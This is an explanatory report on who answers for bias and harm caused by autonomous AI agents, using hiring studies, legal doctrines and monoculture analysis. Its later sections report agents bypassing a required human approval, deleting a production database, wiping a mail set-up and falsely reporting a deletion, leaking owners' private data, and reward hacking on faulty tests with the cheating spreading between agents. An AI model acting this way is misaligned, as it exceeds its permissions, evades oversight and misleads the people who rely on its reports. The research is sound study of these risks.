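# Who is responsible for bias and harm caused by autonomous AI agents

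## What is an AI agent, and what does it mean to answer for one?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions through other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Businesses use agents to write code, serve customers, buy goods and sort job applicants. But one coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another agent diverted computing hardware to mining cryptocurrency. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) cites both incidents in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper written with more than 20 lawyers, academics and company representatives. Several people and companies are involved in making and using any one agent, and according to an article in the Solicitors Journal, there is not yet a comprehensive liability regime to decide which of them is liable.

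There is no agreed definition of an AI agent either, though those in use overlap heavily. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a series of actions, with a language model determining the actions, their order and their number while the system runs. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. In an agent, some of this text consists of commands to "tools", which might query a database, make a web request or send an email. Surrounding software, called the "harness", carries out each command and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next command. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes this loop as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome.

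A financial analyst's agent, for instance, might query a company database, fetch market prices, run a calculation and email the answer. If the price service is down, the agent may try another source, a step that no programmer wrote out in advance. How much damage a wrong step can do depends largely on the agent's permissions. With read-only access to a calendar it can do little harm, and with the right to delete customer records it can do a great deal. (The phrase "agentic AI" often means the same thing, but the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* applies it to systems in which several agents coordinate over longer periods.)

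### The missing human step

IMDA distinguishes AI agents, which take actions themselves, from generative AI, which mostly produces output that a human then acts upon. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot whether an applicant suits a job, and the chatbot gives a bad answer. The recruiter still has to read the answer and turn the applicant down, so a person has a chance to catch the mistake before it hurts anyone. An agent with access to the hiring system can make the same bad judgment and send the rejection email without a person checking it first.

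Older writing on computers and ethics distinguished "open-loop" systems, which recommend a course of action to a person who may ignore it, from "closed-loop" systems, which make the decision and act on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, closed-loop systems create an especially strong illusion that people have handed their responsibility to the machine. People still make decisions, but they make them earlier, when they give the agent its permissions, set the score below which it rejects applicants, and choose to do without a review. Each of these choices covers thousands of cases, and whoever makes it is not considering any particular applicant.

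In practice it can be hard to tell whether a decision includes a human step. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about automated hiring tools in general, not only agents. Employers typically said that hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked who went forward. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring candidates, so they rubber-stamped those scores or never intervened. Its *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many of these employers were probably relying on solely automated decisions. UK law has allowed such decisions more freely since 5 February 2026, subject to safeguards and a right to challenge them, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley's article on the ICO's findings. The article also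 reports the ICO's position that a token review does not turn an automated decision into a human one.

An agent can also bypass a required human approval. Members of IMDA's working group heard of an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent found a workaround and released the fix without his approval.

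### A recruiting agent and the people around it

Hiring is a convenient example because the products already exist. Workday (2026), a large supplier of personnel software, advertises agents that grade candidates against a job's requirements, screen applicants for basic qualifications and book interviews. Business Today's *Recruiters may soon stop searching for candidates* (2026) reports that LinkedIn is connecting its agent, Hiring Assistant, to hundreds of employers' applicant systems. Workday's datasheet does not describe its agents rejecting anyone, but rejection by software is already familiar in automated hiring. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that an application scoring below a set threshold may fail before a recruiter can review it.

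In an invented case, a developer trains a language model and charges other companies to use it. A vendor builds the model into a recruiting agent and sells subscriptions. A supermarket chain, the deployer, has 10,000 applications for 100 trainee posts (the same numbers as a company in the ICO's *Key findings*) and sets the agent to reject low scorers without review. A regional manager, the user, tells it to find reliable people who are likely to stay. One applicant has spent four years out of paid work caring for a small child. The agent treats the gap as a sign that she may leave, scores her below the threshold and emails her a rejection that night. She is a third party because she has no contract with any of the companies.

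| Party | What it knows | What it controls | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's general weaknesses; little about this employer | Training data, built-in safeguards, terms of use | Fees for use of the model |
| Vendor | How the agent performs in tests; little about how each customer will rely on it | The agent's design, standing instructions, tools and approval features | Subscriptions |
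| Deployer | The jobs, the applicants and who gets hired | Permissions, the threshold, human review, whether to use the agent at all | Faster and cheaper hiring |
| Manager (user) | What the job needs; perhaps nothing about how the scores arise | The goal, and any approvals left to the manager | Fewer applications to read |
| Applicant (third party) | Her own record; perhaps not that software made the decision | Her application, and a challenge afterwards | Possibly a quicker answer |

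The entries on control and knowledge mostly follow a working document in the annex to IMDA's paper. The developer can do the most to change how the model behaves but sees the least of how it is used, while the supermarket sees that use up close but cannot retrain the model. As for gains, Workday tells prospective buyers that customers using its agents have cut their cost per hire by 44% and raised recruiters' capacity by 54%. These are marketing figures, but they show that the agents are meant to benefit employers. A wrong rejection harms the applicant first.

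Real chains can be longer. IMDA's annex lists nine kinds of participant, including the firms that supply the tools an agent calls. One company may also fill several roles, as when a developer sells its own agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) counts anyone or anything that makes the initial request as a user, including another AI agent, but below, "user" always means a person. The ICO expects the roles to become harder to sort out when several vendors contribute to one system. It also says, in a January 2026 report quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), that an AI system's agency does not remove human and organisational responsibility for data processing.

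### Four senses of "responsible"

The question of who was responsible for the rejection can mean different things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsible", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his distinctions to sort out arguments about computers. Four senses matter here: having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, owing compensation for it, and having a duty to prevent it.

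Causal responsibility is the least demanding kind. The applicant might have got her interview if any one of the model, the vendor's design, the supermarket's threshold or the manager's goal had been absent, so all four parties helped to cause the rejection. The software did too, since a thing can cause harm without having a mind.

Blame requires more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three usual conditions: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. An engineer at the vendor who noticed during testing that the agent marked down career breaks, and released it anyway under no particular pressure, would meet all three. The manager, who typed a harmless-looking sentence and had never heard of the problem, probably fails the second. If nobody ran the test, it is much less clear whether anyone is to blame.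 Some philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where harm occurs and no person meets the conditions.

Yet another party may have to pay compensation. The supermarket may owe the applicant money even if none of its employees did anything blameworthy, while the engineer may never pay anything.

The duty to prevent harm applies in advance, whether or not anything goes wrong. If the supermarket's head of recruitment is assigned to check the agent's results for bias, that duty exists before the first application arrives. The ICO expects organisations to test for bias regularly, but many of the employers it spoke to had not fully assessed whether their tools produced biased outcomes.

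The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, recommends separating accountability from liability to compensate, because people looking for someone to pay can overlook what everyone else should have done. John Ladd, another philosopher discussed there, adds that one person's responsibility does not cancel anyone else's. In the example, the head of recruitment would have the same duty even if the engineer were to blame.

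### The legal terms

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. Only a legal person, meaning a human being or a body such as a company, can be liable. An AI agent cannot own property or pay damages, so any claim has to be made against a person or company behind it. The companies in the chain often agree in advance, by contract, who bears which loss. Those contracts are of little use to the applicant, because generally only the parties can enforce them.

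Negligence is liability for foreseeable harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused her loss. Her claim against the vendor would depend largely on whether a careful company would have tested for the effect of career breaks before selling the agent.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant took care. The standard example is a defective product. If a kettle explodes, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it ran a careful factory. The claimant still has to prove some things, usually that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the damage.

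Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, such as an employer's liability for what an employee does at work. It fits AI agents badly because they are not legal persons. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior lawyers and academics, took that view in a non-binding July 2026 statement on English law, though an employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee's use of AI. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises the statement's broader conclusion that English law is flexible enough to cope with AI.

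Apportionment divides a loss among the parties who contributed to it. If a court orders the supermarket to pay £10,000 and the vendor's share of responsibility is 40%, the supermarket may be able to recover £4,000 from the vendor. Deciding the vendor's share could itself require a long, technical dispute.

The word "agent" is confusing here because lawyers were using it long before software engineers were. In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, the principal, in dealings with third parties. An estate agent who negotiates for a seller is one example. "Legal agent" is a clearer term for this older sense. The recruiting software is an AI agent, but it cannot be a legal agent because it is not a legal person. The vendor is a company, so it could in principle be the supermarket's legal agent.

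A rejected applicant would probably rely on discrimination law before any of these doctrines. Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. A court can punish the people who instruct the software for their intentions, but not the software itself. If the regional manager tells the agent to pass over everyone above fifty, the manager has intentionally discriminated, even without opening an application.

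Disparate impact can arise even without such an instruction, when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Suppose the agent puts forward 40 of every 100 men but only 25 of every 100 women, because it marks down career breaks and more of the women have taken them. Nobody told it to consider sex, and it may never have seen the applicants' sex on any form. The dispute would then be about whether the supermarket can justify marking down career breaks, for example by showing that they predict who will leave the job. British and EU law draw a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination, although direct discrimination there does not require a hostile motive.

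## How do agents act on bias, and what does scale add?

The supermarket's recruiting agent marked down career breaks without being told to. The model may have learned this in training, or the agent may have inferred it from the manager's preference for people likely to stay. Agents also respond to details that stand in for a protected trait, to the order in which options appear, and to text that they or similar models wrote earlier. Researchers have tested most of these routes, usually by giving models invented résumés or a mock shop. Such experiments are good for isolating a cause, but they are much weaker evidence of how many real people miss out on a job.

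### The order of the options and the wording of the goal

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES, where an AI agent looks at a page of eight products and puts one in the basket. They tested eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each, with random positions and badges and slightly altered prices, ratings and review counts. Because the positions were random, differences in product quality can't explain any effect of position.

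A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents bought it. If Claude Sonnet 4 bought a product 4.5% of the time from the bottom right corner, it would buy it about five times as often from the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned towards the right. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the bias, which remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" label cut it to 8% or 9%.

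Those models date from 2025, but newer ones behave similarly in hiring. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 210 résumés for 14 jobs. They made the résumés by adding or removing known qualifications, so they knew which of two candidates was stronger. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that résumé came second, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. When the models chose from four résumés, they picked the best one most often if it came last.

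Favoring applications because of their order can produce ethnic bias, even though order is not a protected characteristic. An employer that feeds in applications alphabetically would give some surnames a consistent advantage, and surnames differ by ethnic origin. A simple precaution is to run every comparison in both orders, as researchers commonly do.

The ACES experiments also show that agents respond to the stated goal, and that the choice depends on the model where the goal is vague. The default instruction asked for a good product for a typical person and mentioned no particular needs. Given that instruction, the models bought different things. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch in 45% of trials, while the other two models chose it in about 25%. When the researchers told the agents to prioritise price, the agents became more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the "Overall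 Pick" badge. A hiring goal such as "reliable people who are likely to stay" is also vague, and such goals probably let bias into hiring in the same way, though a shopping experiment cannot establish that.

### Training, and details that stand in for a protected trait

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models pairs of applicants who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model received 24,024 pairs, matched to real American job advertisements, and answered yes or no to a phone interview for each applicant. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered yes to applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than to those with Black names. An earlier field experiment, in which researchers sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 points.

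The 13 later models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black names. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, but ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex.

Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal, but they only had finished models to compare. Post-training is the stage at which a developer adjusts a model that has already learned from a large mass of text, so that it follows instructions and behaves acceptably. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) examined the question more directly in *Monocultural Biases* by testing ten open-weight models before and after post-training. In each test, a model chose which of two applicants to call back, and the researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile. They covered 76 occupations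 and queried each model 121,600 times.

Their results on race only partly support the explanation. On average, post-training shifted choices towards Black applicants, but two of the ten models accounted for nearly all of the shift. Post-training lowered the callback rate for older applicants by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the rate fell in eight of the ten models. It also made the models better at choosing applicants whose skills and experience matched the job. In Olmo, the only family with intermediate versions available, the age bias and the largest improvement in selection came from the same step, in which the model learns from example answers. A developer could therefore see its model get better at matching applicants to jobs without noticing that it had become less likely to call back people over 45.

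Removing names and dates does not solve the problem, because other details reveal the same information, as the career break does in the supermarket example. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies, without changing the qualifications. One variant might mention Mandarin and building computers, another Malay and baking. Models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details alone, with scores above 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities.

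Across 18 models, résumés with markers of Chinese or White men tended to rank highest, and those with markers of Malay or Indian women lowest. The gap between the best and worst group averaged 6 or 7 percentage points. In a further test on four models, the Chinese-associated version still won most often, even though the résumés differed only in the stated language and no job required one. Some of the gap in the main test might be defensible, since a robotics club could be evidence of problem-solving ability. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably narrow the gaps, which grew slightly on average. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so real résumés would probably produce weaker effects.

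### Earlier output that returns as input

Many applicants now write their résumés with the same models that employers use to read them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Each model then chose between the human summary and its own version, with neither labelled.

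After controlling for writing quality, the researchers found that the larger models had a "self-preference bias" of 67% to 82% for their own text over human text. The measure is the difference between two probabilities, so 82% means the model would choose its own text about 91 times in 100 and the human text 9 times. In a simulated shortlisting exercise across 24 occupations, candidates who used the employer's model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own. The models' preference for their own text over another model's was weaker and less consistent.

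Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect could reinforce itself as applicants learn which style succeeds and more of them adopt it, leaving everyone else further behind. They did not test this over repeated rounds of hiring.

An agent's decisions can also become its training data. Suppose the vendor retrains the supermarket's agent every year on the records of people who were hired and stayed. Applicants with career breaks hardly appear in those records because the agent rejected them. The records therefore contain little evidence that such applicants would have stayed, so retraining on them would not correct the agent's mistake. How quickly this loop would make the agent worse depends on how often the vendor retrains it and whether anyone adds outside data. Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants would be one way to break the loop.

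When several agents share a task, one agent's output can become another's input within minutes. One agent might summarise an application, another score the summary and a third rank the scores. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) finds that bias can grow along the chain even when each agent shows little of it alone, because later agents uncritically reinforce what earlier ones wrote. In the simulations in *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025), communication between agents spread bias to more than 80% of them and amplified stereotypes more than threefold in the worst cases. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) gave a small share of agents fixed, extreme opinions and let the rest revise their views through discussion. The other agents' views shifted substantially, and with the Llama 3.2 model they shifted faster than a standard mathematical model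 of human opinion would predict.

The evidence does not yet show that adding agents always makes bias worse. One agent could catch another's mistake, and *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that little is known about whether amplification or suppression is stronger when individual agents receive biased instructions. The simulations also measure opinions and stereotypes in text rather than outcomes such as who gets an interview.

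### People who review biased advice

The usual safeguard is to have a person check the agent's recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in an experiment at the University of Washington and Indiana University. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom gave usable answers, and gave them four minutes per decision to choose three of five candidates for interview. Two candidates were White men with suitable résumés, and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was plainly unqualified, which let the researchers discard answers from people who were not paying attention. A careful participant would therefore choose two candidates from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group had the majority.

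Without AI advice, or with balanced advice, participants did not significantly favour either group. They then saw recommendations that the researchers had written to simulate a biased system. For high-paid jobs, participants chose a White majority 90% of the time when the advice recommended only White candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-White candidates. With moderately biased advice, which the researchers mostly modelled on the behaviour of real systems, participants' choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations.

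Even participants who rated the advice as poor shifted towards it in some conditions. Before making their choices, some participants took a test of unconscious associations like those used in workplace bias training. Taking the test appeared to shift selections by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but no individual comparison was statistically significant, so the result is weak evidence for bias training as a remedy.

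Most participants had little or no experience of hiring and faced no consequences for choosing badly. A professional recruiter with a reputation to protect might do better. But the participants saw every résumé and had almost a minute for each, while the managers in the ICO's evidence often did not look at low-scoring candidates. An employer that relies on human review would need some evidence that its reviewers overturn bad recommendations.

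### Monoculture

If one employer's agent wrongly rejects an applicant, she can apply elsewhere, but her chances there depend partly on whether the other employers' agents make the same mistakes. In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar models, so their errors fall on the same people. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory for hiring in 2021, comparing monoculture to a field of near-identical plants that are all vulnerable to one disease. As Bone and colleagues recount, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues showed in 2022 that shared components in training can lead different systems to the same outcomes.

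Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each wrongly rejects her with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If all ten use one model that always gives the same answer about her, the chance is one in five. The table gives the results for 1,000 such applicants, including a middle case where the employers' tools all give the same answer for half of the applicants and err independently on the other half.

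| Per 1,000 qualified applicants | Independent errors | Half shared | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wrongful rejections | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Applicants with at least one wrongful rejection | 893 | 546 | 200 |
| Applicants wrongly rejected by all ten | 0.0001 | 100 | 200 |

The total number of mistakes is the same in each column. With independent errors, nearly everyone suffers a wrongful rejection or two, but almost everyone still gets an offer. With one shared model, 200 people get no offers, while the other 800 suffer no wrongful rejections. An auditor who visited the employers one at a time would find a 20% error rate at each in all three cases, so could not tell the cases apart.

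Real models fall between the extremes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Employers who each buy the best model available from a different supplier may therefore get less variety than they expect.

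The same researchers had 20 models rate résumés and simulated employers who advertise the same job and each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. If they all used the same model, 75% would get none, because every employer would interview the same people. When the employers used a variety of models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% doesn't measure error alone.

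The experiment by Bone and colleagues has a similar complication. They counted an applicant as shut out if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival candidate more often than not. Post-training raised the share of applicants shut out from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models came to agree more about things other than demographic traits, probably including who was better qualified. Employers would want models to agree about qualifications. But the models shut out 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. Qualifications cannot explain that gap, because the researchers varied only names and graduation dates.

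Monoculture may also be less harmful than these figures suggest, because employers still have jobs to fill. If they all want the same few applicants, most employers will be turned down and will make offers to others. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one job. When all the employers used one model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, on average, because the favoured candidates could choose among several offers. Employers did worst at hiring the strongest candidates when they all used one randomly chosen model, and best when they used the latest models from several companies.

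Monoculture need not reduce the number of people in work, but it makes applying repeatedly much less useful to the people the shared model rejects. In the simulation, sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

### Is one shared system easier to correct?

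One argument for shared systems is that a single model is easier to audit and correct than thousands of biased hiring managers. The part about auditing is convincing. Gao and colleagues could show a model the same applicant twice, changing only the name, and repeat this for thousands of job advertisements. A human manager would notice the duplicate. The field experiment on American companies needed about 83,000 fictitious applications to measure bias at 108 employers, none of which could be asked to decide again.

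Human hiring is also a poor standard to protect, given the gap that experiment found. Its one advantage is that companies differed widely in how much they discriminated, so an applicant who faced bias at one had a fair chance of avoiding it at the next.

There is some evidence that models can be corrected too. Across three OpenAI models, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black names in 2024 and no clear gap in 2026. Xu and colleagues tested two simple changes that reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82%: telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut it to 61%, and adding two small models and taking a majority vote cut it to 30%. A vendor could make either change once and every customer would benefit.

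But a change that reaches every customer can do harm just as widely. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference flipped from the bottom row of the page to the top. OpenAI's 2024 model overcorrected, replacing a bias against one group with a smaller bias against another. The rise in age bias after post-training suggests that progress on race and sex, which auditors test most often, is weak evidence of progress on traits they test less.

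An average can also hide large differences that matter to individual applicants. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes and other surnames. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored otherwise identical résumés for a surgeon's job at 30 with one surname and 70 with another. The researchers chose that pair afterwards because it was striking, and there were also large differences in the opposite direction.

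Employers that share a model do not quite share a system, because each adds its own instructions, thresholds and form of review. Roy and colleagues worked out the cutoff score that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A score of 60 would therefore tend to go with a yes from MiniMax-M3 and a no from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the vendor switched models, the supermarket's threshold would mean something different even though the supermarket had not changed it. An audit of the model alone would miss this, so the supermarket would have to test its own set-up again after each change.

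The evidence that shared models are easier to test is much stronger than the evidence that testing leads to lasting correction. A direct comparison would count who the same employers hired before and after they adopted an agent. Even diligent employers would miss the harm from monoculture, because it only shows up when someone compares decisions across companies. Bone and colleagues want central regulators to run standardised audits that measure how far different firms' biases overlap.

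## How does one fault become widespread harm when agents act?

A biased score harms an applicant only when a person or system acts on it. Agents act on their own output, often dozens of times in one task, so even a rare fault can do harm every day. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 actions, and any error spoils the task. A task of 50 actions then has a 0.9999^50, or about 99.5%, chance of success, so about 0.5% of tasks fail. A business that runs 100,000 such tasks a day would have about 500 failures daily.

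At the same error rate, longer tasks would go wrong more often, 4.9% of the time for tasks of 500 actions and 39% for tasks of 5,000. The real rates would be lower, because agents correct some of their errors and some errors do no damage.

### What multiplies an error

Speed matters mainly because people take time to notice a fault. If the business finds this one after three weeks, the agent will already have spoiled more than 10,000 tasks. A clerk with the same failure rate who handled 50 cases a day would have spoiled about five in that time.

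An agent's permissions affect how much damage each error does. In IMDA's example of the coding agent, a company lost its production database, the live data it runs on. Some actions are also much harder to undo than others. A business can correct a wrong entry, but it can't recall an email, and it can't restore deleted records without a backup.

Agents also keep trying when something blocks them. An ordinary program that can't open a file usually stops with an error message, and a person finds out. An agent may look for another way to reach its goal. This is useful when a price service is down, but dangerous when someone put the obstacle there on purpose, because once the agent gets around it, the work continues and no one is alerted.

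The number of copies also matters. The figure of 500 errors a day can mislead because it is based on the assumption that errors occur independently. If they did, the daily count would vary little, falling between about 455 and 545 on 19 days out of 20. The business could budget for refunds, and a checker that caught 99% of the errors would leave about five a day.

Copies of one model can instead all fail at once. Suppose the agents work perfectly until a supplier changes its date format, and every copy then misreads every date until someone fixes the problem that evening. If this happens on one day in 200, the long-run average is still 500 spoiled tasks a day, but all 100,000 failures happen on the same day. Tests on ordinary days would not reveal the flaw. A second copy of the same model would be little use as a checker, because it would misread the dates too.

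Identical agents can interfere with each other even when none of them has made a mistake. In a simulation in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical prompts chose between two services with limited capacity, without seeing one another's choices. To complete the most jobs, the agents had to split between the services. When all nine picked the same one, the group completed fewer jobs than it would have on average if each agent had chosen at random with suitable odds.

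### Broad permissions in *Agents of Chaos*

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents broad permissions and invited people to make them fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email, chat and other tools. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer, isolated from the researchers' own), an email account and a lasting memory, and could run commands. Each agent's owner had set it up, and was therefore its deployer and usually its user. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks, sometimes in good faith and sometimes as attackers.

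In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent confided a fictional password to it and then asked it to delete her email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, and when she kept pressing, it suggested resetting the whole email account. She approved this twice, and the agent wiped its own mail set-up, which the owner had to reinstall by hand. The agent had reported that the secret had been deleted, but the owner could still see the email on the mail provider's website.

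The same agent also sent a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and then the full text of nine. Another agent disclosed its fictional owner's Social Security and bank account numbers. The agents did refuse some requests that looked plainly suspicious.

Responsibility for the wiped mail is hard to assign to one person. The researcher asked for the reset, but she had no authority over the account. The owner had given the agent the power to destroy its mail set-up but no tool for deleting a single email. The model's developer had shaped how the agent weighed a stranger's secret against its owner's interests. Shapira and colleagues ask who is responsible when the values set by a developer and an owner conflict, and say they have no answer.

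They also leave open whether a privacy leak is the fault of the person who requested the emails or of whoever built the agent without enough safeguards. There would be little doubt that a real thief was to blame, but thieves are often hard to find, so the people whose emails leaked would still want to know whether anyone else owed them compensation.

The study shows that these failures can happen, but its design could not show how often. The researchers were looking for single counterexamples in early-stage software. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and people prompted most of the agents' actions.

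### Faults that spread from agent to agent

The agents in that study mostly dealt with people. A fault can also spread between agents when they build on one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid recorded the design and predictions of each experiment before running it. The experiments used six commercial models, but about 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

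Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Its instructions were not to cheat on the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test. In most of the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, in which an automatic check had marked every submission that passed the tests as accepted.

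The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
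| An accepted cheat and an honest teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Labels and warnings made a difference, but the cheat also showed other agents a method that worked. That is probably why rejecting it helped less than one might expect. The reviewer in the fifth row approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat also cheated.

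Agents also began cheating without an example to follow. In the first round of one experiment, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

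Vaid tested how far one agent's cheating could spread by planting a cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Every agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Where they posted warnings, it was 12% after the same three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

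The habit did not always last. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one). But the gap mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions against a general ranking of models, because another research group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

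A developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna by itself would have measured a cheating rate of 7%, while a business that put the same model into a team with an automatic check could have got 94%. The business (or its vendor) was better placed than the developer to discover the problem, because it wrote the acceptance rule and decided what went into the shared record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance.

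### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team can also do harm because each agent sticks to its own part of the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models, comparing single agents with teams of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The single agent built all of it, while in the team a manager agent split the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another.

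The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The researchers had made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times per model on synthetic patient records.

Software built by teams of Mythos Preview agents, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than software built by single agents. The test set had 28 patients with sepsis, so the teams' software missed 16 or 17 more of them on average. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a good result on one task was a poor guide to results on the other.

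Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Psychologists use the term for bystanders who would help in an emergency if alone but hold back in a group. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished system to see whether it harmed patients. When they found a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Differences in testing, discovering and trying to fix harm accounted statistically for 84% of the gap. The explanation was much weaker for the news task, where it held consistently for only one model.

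Each agent's behaviour was sensible in a way, since developers train models to follow instructions and stay within the task. The fault lay in how the work was divided, which left nobody responsible for the whole system. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models but not others.

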